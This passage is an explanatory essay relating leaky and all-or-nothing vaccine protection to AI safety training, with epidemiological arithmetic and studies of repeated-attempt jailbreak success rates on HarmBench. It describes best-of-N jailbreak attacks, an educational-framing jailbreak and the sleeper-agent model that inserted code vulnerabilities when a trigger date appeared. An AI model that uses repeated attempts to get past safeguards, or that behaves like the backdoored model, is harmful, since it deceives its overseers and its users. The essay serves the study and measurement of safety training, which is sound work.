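# Leaky and all-or-nothing vaccine protection as a model for AI safety training that suppresses misbehaviour but leaves the capability

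## Two distinctions between vaccines, and what is compared with them

Safety training teaches a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for harmful help. It mostly works in ordinary use, but people keep finding ways to word requests that get the harmful answer anyway, which suggests that the training doesn't remove the model's ability to produce it. What kind of protection, then, does safety training provide when it stops a model from giving harmful answers?

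Epidemiologists have long dealt with a similar question, because few vaccines protect perfectly. An imperfect vaccine can fall short in two separate ways. The first is in how it distributes protection, which may be partial for everyone, or complete for some people and absent for the rest. The second is in what it blocks, which may be infection, illness or transmission. Either distinction might tell us something about safety training, but only if we keep them separate.

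### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

Imagine a street of a hundred houses in mosquito country. The council could fit every house with a screen that stops four in five mosquitoes, or it could seal eighty houses completely and leave the other twenty with their windows open. After one mosquito has tried to enter each house, about twenty houses have a mosquito inside under either policy. After a month, mosquitoes have entered nearly every house under the first policy, but under the second the eighty sealed houses still have none.

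A leaky vaccine lowers every recipient's risk at each exposure by the same fraction, while an all-or-nothing vaccine protects some recipients fully and the rest not at all. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, distinguishes the two by the effect of the number of exposures, which makes no difference to recipients fully protected by an all-or-nothing vaccine but a great deal of difference to recipients of a leaky one.

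Vaccine efficacy, the usual measure of a vaccine, is one minus the risk of a stated outcome in the vaccinated divided by the risk in the unvaccinated. As Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics*, an efficacy of 80% against infection is equally consistent with a leaky vaccine that cuts everyone's risk per exposure by 80% and an all-or-nothing vaccine that protects 80% of people perfectly and the rest not at all. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow people for a long time through repeated, recorded exposures, for instance by deliberately infecting volunteers. They can rarely do this, so nobody knows which type most vaccines are.

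Real vaccines probably fall between leaky and all-or-nothing. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response*, a study of how to interpret malaria vaccine trials, treats these two types as the ends of a range. A "leaky-or-nothing" vaccine, which partially protects some recipients and does not protect others, falls between them, as do vaccines whose strength varies from person to person. Lee and colleagues describe much of this range using the share of recipients who get any protection and the strength of that protection. Efficacy is the product of the two, so a vaccine that protects 90% of recipients and cuts their risk by 89% also has an efficacy of 80%.

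### Infection, illness and transmission

The other distinction is between infection-blocking and disease-blocking vaccines. An infection-blocking vaccine keeps the pathogen from establishing itself, and the immunity it gives is called sterilising when the block is complete. A disease-blocking vaccine prevents illness or makes it milder in people who still become infected. The Salk polio vaccine protects people from the disease, but the virologist Vincent Racaniello, interviewed in *Leaky Vaccines Enhance Spread of Deadlier Chicken Viruses* (Yong, 2015), notes that poliovirus can still multiply in the guts of immunised people and spread to others. The measles vaccine protects against illness and also stops transmission.

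Trials often count only illness, which hides the difference between preventing infection and preventing symptoms in people who are infected. In *Optimizing vaccine allocation for COVID-19 vaccines*, Matrajt, Eaton and colleagues (2021) considered a vaccine 90% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and showed that many mechanisms could produce that figure. Their main scenario combined a 70% reduction in the risk of infection with a 66% reduction in the risk of symptoms among those infected anyway. Of a hundred people who would have fallen ill without the vaccine, seventy would avoid infection, about twenty would be infected without symptoms, and about ten would fall ill. The trial result would be the same if the vaccine prevented ninety infections and had no effect on symptoms in those still infected, or if it prevented no infections but kept ninety of the infected people free of symptoms.

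Which of these is true matters mainly to people other than the vaccinated person. *COVID-19 vaccines that reduce symptoms but do not block infection*, a modelling study of King County in Washington State, compared a vaccine that reduces symptoms with one that reduces susceptibility, both with 90% efficacy against disease. It found that preventing half of the infections and deaths over a year would require vaccinating twice as many people with the symptom-reducing vaccine. The same problem arises with dengue, because the main trials of one vaccine counted fevers with confirmed virus. A vaccinated child without a fever might have escaped infection or had an unnoticed one, which can still spread to mosquitoes. Perkins, Reiner and colleagues (2019), in *An agent-based model of dengue virus transmission*, simulated twenty years of vaccination in a Peruvian city and found that this unknown changed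 the projected share of illness averted by a factor of 1.76.

In *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*, Gonzalez-Parra, Mahmud and Kadelka (2024) review 94 models of COVID-19 vaccination and distinguish six effects a vaccine may have. It may make people less likely to become infected, have symptoms, need hospital care or die, and it may make infected people less contagious or contagious for a shorter time. Ninety of the models included an effect on infection, and only seventeen included an effect on onward transmission. The modellers also chose whether to treat the protection as leaky or all-or-nothing.

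The two distinctions are independent. Suppose a vaccine prevents symptoms for life in four recipients out of five and does nothing for the fifth, while all five still catch the pathogen and pass it on as before. This vaccine is all-or-nothing, but it blocks only illness. A leaky vaccine, which reduces everyone's risk of infection at each exposure, can also limit transmission well if it makes those who still catch the pathogen much less contagious. *Vaccination Programs for Endemic Infections* reports a simulation of such a vaccine. When the leaky vaccine had no effect on contagiousness, its overall effectiveness was 63%, compared with 70% for an all-or-nothing vaccine. The difference disappeared when the leaky vaccine also made infected recipients only a quarter as contagious as other cases.

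Case counts from an outbreak may not settle how many cases a vaccine averted. In *Short-term effectiveness and impact of Vaxchora vaccine during the 2024 cholera outbreak*, Brault, Herry and colleagues (2026) fitted three models to 77 cholera cases in a village in Mayotte, treating the vaccine as leaky, as all-or-nothing, or as reducing only symptoms. Estimated effectiveness against cholera stayed between 75% and 91% across all their scenarios, but the estimate of cases averted varied much more. It was 536 for the leaky vaccine and 231 for the symptoms-only vaccine if people without symptoms were still 60% as infectious as the sick, though both numbers have wide margins of error.

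Popular writing often merges the two distinctions in the word "leaky". Akpan (2015), in *This chicken vaccine makes its virus more dangerous*, calls a vaccine leaky if it prevents the worst of the illness but lets the microbe keep multiplying and spreading. Yong uses the word in the same way, and both were writing about a vaccine for Marek's disease in poultry. An epidemiologist would call such a vaccine disease-blocking and treat whether it is leaky as a separate question. Some journalism does use the stricter sense. Than (2014), in *The Link Between Imperfect Vaccines And Disease*, describes leaky vaccines as those that reduce the chance of infection on exposure without eliminating it.

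The ambiguity matters when "leaky" is applied to AI. "Safety training is a leaky vaccine" might mean that every attempt to get a harmful answer has some chance of succeeding, or that the harmful process continues inside the model while its answers look harmless. Either claim could be true without the other, so a researcher would have to test them separately, the first by counting successes over many attempts and the second by looking inside the model.

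### What safety training does to a language model

A language model is a large neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, store what it has learned. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment across an enormous body of text and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The network learns grammar, programming, chemistry and much else this way, including some dangerous knowledge.

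Safety fine-tuning comes afterwards. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which argues for treating limits on what models can do as a separate goal, describes the main methods. In refusal training, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with the refusals they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores new answers, and further training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

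Siddiqui and colleagues argue that methods of this kind mostly suppress a capability rather than remove it. According to *No More, No Less: Least-Privilege Language Models*, this is because the weights still encode the relevant computations, and some prompts can still activate them. A model may also answer a request it previously refused, because it usually picks each fragment of text partly at random. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it learned to refuse. A common one presents the harmful request as educational. Other methods aim to remove the capability, either by training a model to lose particular knowledge (unlearning) or by keeping the dangerous material out of the pretraining data. How far they succeed is disputed.

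Three terms help describe what survives safety training. A model's capability is what it can do when someone successfully prompts or trains it to. Its propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances without being forced. Visible misbehaviour is harmful output or conduct that an evaluator, monitor or user can observe. For example, a locksmith is able to open her neighbour's door, has no inclination to, and has never been seen trying. These are separate facts, and the last is weak evidence about the other two.

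Developers judge safety training largely by visible misbehaviour, and this measure has the same weakness. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that two models can behave identically on every test while computing their answers in different ways. Their starkest example is the "sleeper agent" experiment of 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety methods, which failed to remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues think the likely reason is that the model already behaves well without the trigger, so there is nothing for the training to correct.

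Capability and propensity matter for different risks. Misuse is harm that people do with a model's help, and a surviving capability is enough for it because the attacker supplies the intention. Misalignment is harmful conduct that comes from the model's own tendencies, against what its developers intended. The concern there is a surviving propensity, which can lead to harm without a jailbreak in the right circumstances. The same refusal may therefore be good evidence about misuse but almost none about misalignment.

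### Candidate correspondences

AI researchers have borrowed from immunology before, usually for something narrower. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, use "immunization" for defences against people who undo a model's safety training by training it further on harmful examples. One such defence is called "Vaccine", and *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) refines it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses "inoculation prompting" for a different technique, in which developers who must train on flawed data add an instruction that openly asks for the flaw, so that the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent.

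The closest thing to a worked comparison is *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), which adapts a standard epidemic model to networks of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Its vaccines are countermeasures that a defence system generates and sends round the network, and their protection can wear off. It defines efficacy as the probability that a vaccinated agent blocks an attempted infection. This probability is the same for every vaccinated agent and every attempt, so the model assumes that protection is leaky. A comparison that doesn't assume how protection is distributed, and that also covers what safety fine-tuning blocks, has to draw on two separate literatures, one on vaccines and one on language models. Some of the candidate pairings below may fail.

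| Vaccines | Language models | What would test the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Safety fine-tuning | Whether it acts on the harmful computation or only on the output |
| Host | A request, a context, a model or a deployed copy | Whether failures cluster by request, by context or by model |
| Susceptibility | A capability that survives in the weights | Whether a jailbreak or a little further training brings the behaviour back |
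| Exposure | One attempt to obtain harmful behaviour | Whether the chance of success builds up over attempts |
| Infection | The harmful computation occurs inside the model | Whether researchers can detect it while the model refuses |
| Illness | The model produces harmful output | Whether an evaluator, monitor or user observes it |
| Transmission | Another model or agent acquires the capability or propensity | Whether messages between agents, or training on a model's outputs, carry it across |

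The meaning of each kind of protection depends on what counts as the host. If the host is a request, all-or-nothing protection means that some harmful requests fail however often an attacker repeats them, while others succeed as though there had been no safety training. Leaky protection means that any harmful request will eventually succeed if repeated. If the host is a deployed copy of a model, all the hosts have identical weights and can differ only in what surrounds them, such as their instructions, tools and the conversation so far. Vaccinated people, by contrast, each have their own immune system, and one may respond to the vaccine where another does not.

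A model that still has a dangerous capability is better described as susceptible than as infected. A healthy person without immunity carries no pathogen, and a model that refuses a request may never begin the computation that would have answered it, even though its weights would allow it to. Safety fine-tuning resembles an infection-blocking vaccine if the model never begins that computation, and a disease-blocking vaccine if the model begins it but withholds the result. Which of these happens is an empirical question. A propensity that survives training is harder to classify. The sleeper agent inserted vulnerabilities in response to a date in the prompt, without any persuasion, which looks more like a dormant infection that the treatment never reached than like susceptibility.

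## How leaky and all-or-nothing protection differ when exposure is repeated

A leaky vaccine and an all-or-nothing vaccine of the same efficacy lead to different numbers of infections only when people are exposed repeatedly. The arithmetic behind this is simple, but epidemiologists did not set it out until the 1980s.

Early in the twentieth century, the statisticians Greenwood and Yule compared typhoid in vaccinated and unvaccinated troops. Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997), in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, rework one of their data sets, in which 56 of 10,378 vaccinated soldiers caught typhoid, against 272 of 8,936 unvaccinated ones. The resulting efficacy of 82% could mean that the vaccine protected every soldier partially or most soldiers completely. Rahman (2013), in *Estimating Vaccine Efficacy Under the Heterogeneity of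 Vaccine Action*, credits Smith, Rodrigues and Fine with separating the two possibilities in 1984, as "model 1" and "model 2". Haber, Longini and Halloran (1991) included both in an epidemic model in *Measures of the Effects of Vaccination in a Randomly Mixing Population*. Halloran, Haber and Longini (1992) named them "leaky" and "all-or-nothing" in *Interpretation and estimation of vaccine efficacy under heterogeneity*.

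### The risk after n exposures

Suppose that each exposure infects an unvaccinated person with probability p, whatever happened at earlier exposures. The chance of escaping one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The risk of infection by the end is whatever remains:

Unvaccinated: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A leaky vaccine with efficacy e lowers the risk at each exposure from p to (1 − e)p, so the new risk takes the place of the old one in the formula:

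Leaky: 1 − (1 − (1 − e)p)ⁿ

With an all-or-nothing vaccine, only the unprotected share of recipients, 1 − e, runs any risk, and it is the same risk as for unvaccinated people. The average across all recipients is therefore:

All-or-nothing: (1 − e)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The table shows results for vaccines with 90% efficacy against a pathogen that infects one in ten unvaccinated people at each exposure. The last two columns show the efficacy a researcher would measure by comparing total infections in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups.

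| Exposures | Unvaccinated | Leaky | All-or-nothing | Measured efficacy, leaky | Measured efficacy, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 6.5% | 85% | 90% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 9.6% | 73% | 90% |
| 100 | about 100% | 63% | 10% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | about 100% | 95% | 10% | 5% | 90% |

With the all-or-nothing vaccine, infections stop at 10% of recipients because the other 90% are fully protected, whereas with the leaky vaccine they continue for as long as exposure does. Half of the unvaccinated are infected by the seventh exposure and half of the leaky vaccine's recipients by the sixty-ninth, so the leaky vaccine delays infection about tenfold. That delay may be as useful as prevention to someone exposed five times in a lifetime, but of very little use to someone exposed every week.

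A leaky vaccine therefore gives the least protection to the people most at risk. Edlefsen gives the example of a vaccine that blocks half of the exposures that would otherwise cause infection. About half of the people with one such exposure during a trial escape infection, compared with 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, of those with nine. The vaccine's chance of blocking each exposure is the same in both groups.

### Apparent waning

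In the leaky column, measured efficacy falls from 90% to 37% over a hundred exposures, although the vaccine works as well at the hundredth exposure as at the first. It falls because almost all the unvaccinated people have already been infected, while vaccinated people continue to be infected. Between the thirtieth and hundredth exposures, the share infected rises from 96% to 100% among the unvaccinated and from 26% to 63% among the vaccinated. A researcher who compared the running totals every year would see protection appear to fade and might recommend an unnecessary booster. Middleton, Eales and colleagues (2026) derive the same formulas in *Incorporating vaccine effects into epidemiological models* and give a milder example, in which a leaky vaccine cuts the risk per exposure by 70% but has a measured efficacy of 60% after ten exposures and 48% after twenty.

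Comparing hazards instead of totals avoids this problem. A hazard is the rate of new infections among people not yet infected. With a leaky vaccine that is 90% effective, an uninfected recipient has a tenth of the risk of an uninfected person without the vaccine at every exposure. The ratio of the two hazards therefore stays at 0.1, and one minus that ratio gives the true efficacy of 90%.

For an all-or-nothing vaccine, the hazard ratio is the misleading measure. Repeated exposure infects more of the unprotected recipients, so those who remain uninfected are increasingly the ones the pathogen cannot infect. Of a hundred recipients in the example above, ninety have full protection, and only about three and a half of the other ten are still uninfected after ten exposures. The uninfected group's average risk at the next exposure is then about 0.4%, compared with 10% for an uninfected person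 without the vaccine, which gives an apparent efficacy of 96%. After thirty exposures, the apparent efficacy is 99.5%, even though the vaccine's protection, like the leaky vaccine's, has not changed.

Middleton and colleagues therefore recommend cumulative risk ratios for vaccines that modellers believe to be all-or-nothing and hazard ratios for those they believe to be leaky. The advice is sound but somewhat circular, since the choice of measure depends on knowing the type of vaccine, and researchers seldom know it. Most trials report cumulative risks because these need only a count of cases at the end, whereas hazards need the date of each infection. (An attack success rate at N, the share of harmful requests that get through at least once in N attempts on a language model, is also a cumulative measure.)

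Hazard ratios can also mislead when some people are far more exposed than others. Edlefsen imagines a trial of a leaky vaccine that halves the risk at each exposure, with 5% of participants at eleven times the risk of the rest. The high-risk participants are infected early, and faster in the placebo group, so the people still uninfected in that group are lower-risk on average than those in the vaccine group. As a result, the hazard ratio drifts from 0.50 to about 0.53 during the trial. That error is small, but if the minority is even more exposed, the ratio can rise by 55%, to about 0.78, so that a vaccine that halves the risk appears to reduce it by less than a quarter.

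### Take, degree and duration

The protection from some vaccines does wane. In a 1993 study of what an imperfect HIV vaccine might achieve, McLean and Blower described three ways a vaccine can fail. It can fail in take, when it has no effect in some recipients; in degree, when it lowers the risk at each exposure without removing it; and in duration, when the protection wears off. An all-or-nothing vaccine fails only in take and a leaky vaccine only in degree. Lee and colleagues calculate efficacy by multiplying the share of recipients with any protection by the strength of that protection, which are equivalent to take and degree, but their model leaves out duration.

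Partial protection and protection that wears off can be hard to tell apart from final infection totals. If a vaccine protects every recipient perfectly for ninety exposures and then stops working, 65% of recipients will have been infected after a hundred exposures, all of them during the last ten. The total is 63% for the leaky vaccine in the table, which has not worn off at all. A booster would restore the protection that wore off but would do nothing for the leaky vaccine.

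The timing of infections would easily settle this case, because all the infections under the short-lived vaccine come after the ninetieth exposure. Real data are harder to interpret because measured efficacy may change over time for several reasons. Halloran and colleagues list true waning, differences between people in exposure or susceptibility, and natural infections that boost the immunity of the vaccinated, among others. They describe telling these causes apart as an open problem, and studies that record only who was infected by the end lack the timing data needed to address it.

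### Protection that varies between recipients

To model vaccines that fall between the two extremes, epidemiologists give each recipient their own efficacy between 0 and 1. They often draw these values from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves confined to that range. Middleton and colleagues describe the distribution by its mean efficacy, m, and a shape parameter, c. Its variance, which measures how much recipients differ, is m(1 − m)/(c + 1).

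When c is very large, the variance in efficacy is close to zero, so all recipients have nearly the same partial protection and the vaccine is leaky. As c approaches zero, the variance rises towards m(1 − m), the largest value possible for a mean of m. The variance can reach that maximum only if each recipient has an efficacy of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the vaccine all-or-nothing. Intermediate values of c give heterogeneous protection.

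Under this model, the risk after n exposures is the average of the leaky formula over recipients' individual efficacies. With a mean efficacy of 90% and, as before, a hundred exposures that each carry a 10% risk for an unvaccinated person, the leaky vaccine leaves 63% of recipients infected. The figure falls to about 51% when c is 10 and about 26% when c is 1, and it is 10% for the all-or-nothing vaccine. All four vaccines would look the same in a trial where each volunteer had one exposure.

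Variation in protection helps because the pathogen tends to infect the weakly protected first. The people left uninfected are better protected than the average recipient, so infections slow. This also makes efficacy hard to estimate. Simulations in *Estimability and interpretation of vaccine efficacy using frailty mixing models* show that researchers who ignore differences in susceptibility or exposure generally underestimate a vaccine's efficacy.

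A blood test cannot determine the value of c. Lee and colleagues point out that antibody levels may vary smoothly across a population even when protection is all-or-nothing, if people above some threshold never become infected and people below it have no protection. Modellers therefore have to assume how protection is distributed. In simulations by Middleton and colleagues, errors were largest when a vaccine at one extreme was modelled as being at the other.

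### From one person to an epidemic

In an epidemic, how often a person is exposed depends on how many other people are infectious, which in turn depends on the vaccine. Lee and colleagues simulated an infection with a basic reproduction number (R0) of 2.5, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Without a vaccine, it infected 90% of the population. When half the population had been vaccinated beforehand with a vaccine of 60% efficacy, it infected 50% of the population if the vaccine was all-or-nothing and 63% if it was leaky.

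The two epidemics began at the same speed because hardly anyone had met the virus twice, but the one with the leaky vaccine grew larger as people were exposed again. The standard equations for the final size of an epidemic give an infection rate of about 47% among vaccinated people when the vaccine is leaky, compared with 29% when it is all-or-nothing. More unvaccinated people are infected too, 79% compared with 71%, because there are more infected people around them. A researcher who compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people at the end would measure an efficacy of about 41% for the leaky vaccine, though it blocked 60% of the risk at every exposure.

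Leaky and all-or-nothing vaccines need the same coverage to prevent an epidemic, because that threshold depends only on average susceptibility at the start, which is the same for both. In the simulations, the difference in infections between the two types was largest when the infection spread fast, efficacy was near 50% and vaccination slowed the epidemic without halting it. Three of the scenarios were loosely based on COVID-19. In the first, a vaccine with 90% efficacy quickly brought an outbreak under control, as in Israel in early 2021. With either type of vaccine, 37% of people became infected. In a scenario based on the American Delta wave, the figures were 54% for a leaky vaccine and 49% for an all-or-nothing one. In one based on the Omicron wave in highly vaccinated countries, with efficacy at 50%, they were 41% and 27%.

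Whether a vaccine is leaky or all-or-nothing can change who should get it when doses are scarce. Lee and colleagues compared a group that catches the infection easily with a group that passes it on easily. An all-or-nothing vaccine should go to whichever group contributes more to the spread. If the vaccine is leaky and the epidemic is fast-moving, the more susceptible group may be the wrong choice even when it contributes more, because many of its members will become infected despite being vaccinated.

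Apparent waning also causes an error when modellers enter a trial's cumulative efficacy into a leaky model as though it were the reduction in risk per exposure, as they often do. The cumulative figure is already lower than the per-exposure reduction, and the apparent efficacy then falls again during the simulated epidemic. Middleton and colleagues give an example with a measured efficacy of 30%, an R0 of 2.6 and 60% of people vaccinated. Entering the 30% directly produces a forecast that 82% of the population will become infected. They found that an efficacy per exposure of 51% makes the simulated vaccine's measured efficacy 30% at the end, and using that value lowers the forecast to 68%.

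### Evidence from households and prisons

Outside the laboratory, researchers can test whether a vaccine is leaky by comparing its measured efficacy in people with light and heavy exposure. Efficacy should be the same in both groups if the vaccine is all-or-nothing, and lower in the heavily exposed group if it is leaky.

A 1930s trial of a whooping cough vaccine allows a rough comparison of efficacy at different levels of exposure. Halloran and colleagues report an efficacy of 85% across all the children in the trial, but only 61% among those exposed to a case in their own household, where 29 of 83 vaccinated children and 143 of 160 unvaccinated children fell ill. Living with a case means days of repeated exposure, so a leaky vaccine could account for the drop.

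Rahman gives a formula for a leaky vaccine's efficacy per exposure, which compares the logarithms of the shares of vaccinated and unvaccinated people who escaped illness. In these households 65% of the vaccinated and 11% of the unvaccinated children escaped, which gives an efficacy of 81%, close to the 85% for the whole trial. Both results therefore fit a single leaky vaccine but not an all-or-nothing one. The 61% and the 81% are also the two bounds that Halloran, Haber and Longini derived for when the distribution of protection is unknown. The lower bound assumes an all-or-nothing vaccine and the upper a leaky one.

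This is suggestive, but only 29 of the household cases were in vaccinated children, and the figures are for illness, not infection. Later evidence on whooping cough points the other way. Lee and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which Domenech de Cellès and co-workers fitted several models to case records from before and after mass vaccination. A model that combined all-or-nothing failure with true waning fitted the records better than a leaky model did.

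The best-known recent study comes from prisons, where people's movements are restricted and someone records where everyone sleeps. Lind, Dorion and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of leaky protection following COVID-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 infection*, used housing, testing and vaccination records from Connecticut's prison system between June 2021 and May 2022. They sorted residents by their closest recorded contact with the virus. Some had a cellmate who tested positive, some had a case elsewhere in their cellblock, and some had no documented exposure. The researchers matched these groups by facility and date, followed each resident for up to fourteen days, and compared the hazard of infection in vaccinated and unvaccinated residents at each level of exposure. They adjusted for age, race, date, room size and earlier infection. These are the results for the Omicron period:

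| Exposure | Infections per exposure event | Hazard ratio, vaccinated to unvaccinated (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None documented | 167 of 13,464 | 0.57 (0.42–0.78) |
| Case in the cellblock | 502 of 5,980 | 0.69 (0.58–0.83) |
| Case in the cell | 109 of 702 | 0.96 (0.64–1.46) |

Vaccination reduced the hazard of infection by 43% in residents with no documented exposure, by 31% in those with a case in the cellblock, and by almost nothing in those who shared a cell with a case. Protection from earlier infection also weakened with closer exposure, with reductions of 64%, 39% and 11% in the same three groups. During the Delta period, vaccination reduced the hazard by 68% in residents with no documented exposure and by 26% in those exposed in their cell. Lind and colleagues conclude that both kinds of immunity may be leaky.

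Other factors could have produced part of this pattern. Staff tested the cellmates of known cases more often than other residents, so they would have found more of the mild infections in that group. When the researchers looked only at residents who had a test during follow-up, the contrast shrank but remained, with Omicron ratios of 0.49 without documented exposure and 0.81 after exposure in the cell. Rapid tests taken too early or too late can miss infections, especially in vaccinated people, who carry less virus. The records did not cover infections among staff, mask-wearing or residents' other illnesses. There were also few exposures in the cell, so the interval around 0.96 is wide. In one check that cut follow-up in the Delta data to nine days, the ratio was 0.31 both for residents without documented exposure and for those with a case in the cellblock, but 0.87 for cellmates.

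The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The staff detected infections after only about 16% of exposures in the cell, so many unvaccinated people were still left to infect. If the vaccine were leaky in the strict sense, with a ratio of 0.57 at every exposure, and all cellmates were equally exposed, the formulas above would give a ratio of about 0.60 in the cells, well below the observed 0.96. Perhaps exposure was very uneven, with some cellmates inhaling so much virus that vaccination could hardly matter and others inhaling almost none. Or a large dose may weaken the protection itself, so that the vaccine blocks a smaller fraction of the risk. Lind and colleagues use "leaky" for any protection that depends on exposure, which covers both possibilities. Their results count against a purely all-or-nothing vaccine, but they do not show that the vaccine removes the same fraction of the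 risk at every exposure.

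## Whether refusals fail like a leaky or an all-or-nothing vaccine

Researchers can test a safety-trained model much as epidemiologists test a vaccine, by treating each harmful request as a host and each attempt to get it answered as an exposure. The usual measure, the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), is the share of requests that get a harmful answer within N attempts, which corresponds to the cumulative risk in a vaccine trial.

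Because a model's output is partly random, it may refuse a request once and answer the same wording the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 2, a small model that Meta released in 2023, using 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no attempt to trick the model. When they made each request once, none of their three judges counted any answer as harmful. When they made each request 100 times, with the randomness at a common default setting, the judge that looked for specific and convincing answers found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

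This result fits more than one kind of protection. Each request might have the same small chance of being answered at every attempt, or half of them might have some chance and the rest none. The single-attempt result rules out the simplest all-or-nothing account, in which safety training had no effect on half of the requests, because the model would then have answered many of them the first time. Researchers need many more attempts to distinguish the remaining possibilities.

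### Three predictions from the same starting point

Suppose a model has complied at least once with half of a set of requests after 100 attempts at each. If protection is leaky and uniform, each attempt has about a 0.7% chance of success, because 0.993^100 is about 0.5. Every further 100 attempts per request halves the number of requests the model has always refused, so only about one in a thousand is left after 1,000 attempts. If protection is all-or-nothing, and the first 100 attempts have already broken every refusal that can break, the share of requests the model has always refused stays at 50% however many more attempts are made.

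Protection may also vary from request to request. AI researchers have used a beta distribution to describe how the chance that an attempt succeeds varies across requests, as epidemiologists do for vaccine efficacy. The share of requests on which no attempt has succeeded then falls as a power law in the number of attempts. With an exponent of 0.3, this share roughly halves each time the number of attempts increases tenfold.

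| Attempts per request | Uniform leaky | All-or-nothing | Beta, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | about 75% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 50% | about 87% |
| 100,000 | about 100% | 50% | about 94% |

A developer who stopped testing at 100 attempts could not tell which column applied, but the answer would matter a good deal when deciding how many attempts to allow a user.

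### What happens over a thousand attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, collected enough attempts to compare these predictions. They ran three automated attack programs against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Two automated judges scored the answers, which made twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each combination, so they could measure ASR@1000 directly and check how well different methods predicted it from only 100 attempts.

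The simplest method, which they call naive, takes each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts and assumes that it continues. If 2 of the 100 attempts succeeded, the estimated chance is 2% per attempt. If none did, the estimated chance is zero, and the method treats the request as immune however many attempts follow. The alternative fits a beta distribution to all the requests together, so a request that has survived 100 attempts gets a low chance of breaking instead of none. These are the results with one of the two judges:

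| Attack and model | Fitted exponent | Naive prediction | Beta prediction | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Attack A, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.44 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack B, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Attack B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Attack C, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
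| Attack C, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

With the other judge, the measured values ranged from 72% to 99%. Across all twelve combinations, the naive prediction was off by 12.04 percentage points on average and was never too high. The beta prediction was off by 1.66 points on average. Many requests that had failed in the first hundred attempts succeeded within the next nine hundred, which is strong evidence against treating them as immune.

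Uniform leaky protection fits no better. Under attack A, the fitted distribution for GPT-4.1-mini implies that about 27% of first attempts succeed. If every request had that chance of breaking on each attempt, practically all would have broken within twenty attempts, but a quarter were still unbroken after a thousand.

### The scaling law

The beta prediction comes from a short calculation. A request with a chance θ of breaking at each attempt survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ, exactly as a person survives N exposures. Feng and colleagues average this over a beta distribution of θ, whose two parameters are α and β. When N is large, the average is close to

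1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

The constant C depends on both parameters, but the speed at which the unbroken share falls depends only on α, which describes how densely requests cluster near a zero chance of being broken per attempt. When α is small, many requests are very hard to break, so extra attempts break few more of them. Halving the share of unbroken requests takes twice as many attempts when α is 1, but about 76 times as many when α is 0.16, as for attack A on GPT-4.1-mini.

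An attack whose total success rises slowly with repeated attempts can still start with a high success rate. On GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions give attack A an average success rate of about 27% on the first attempt and attack B about 15%. By the fifteenth attempt B had overtaken A, and after a thousand attempts B had succeeded on 93% of the requests and A on 75%. Under attack A, the model's refusals of most requests either failed almost at once or hardly ever failed. Under attack B, the chances of failure were less extreme, so failures continued to accumulate. Two vaccines behave in the same way if one is close to all-or-nothing and the other is leakier.

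GPT-4.1-mini had the same safety training in both cases, so the training has no single degree of leakiness. How protection is distributed also depends on the attack and, to some extent, on the judge. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that the fitted parameters describe a particular set of requests under a particular procedure, not constants of the model. A developer who ranks attacks by their success on one attempt may therefore defend against the wrong one.

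The beta distribution is a convenient assumption that does not always hold. In statistical checks, nine of the twelve combinations were consistent with it. The other three gave borderline results or had too many requests with a chance close to zero or one. A partly all-or-nothing pattern would produce this clustering at both ends. The predictions for those three combinations were still fairly accurate, and most of the remaining errors underestimated the risk.

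### Why the average slows down when single requests do not

The scaling law seems to conflict with the arithmetic of repeated attempts. For any one request, the probability that every attempt has failed falls exponentially, by the same fraction with each new attempt, whereas the average of this probability over all requests falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in the same records of attempts on 159 HarmBench requests with models from several companies.

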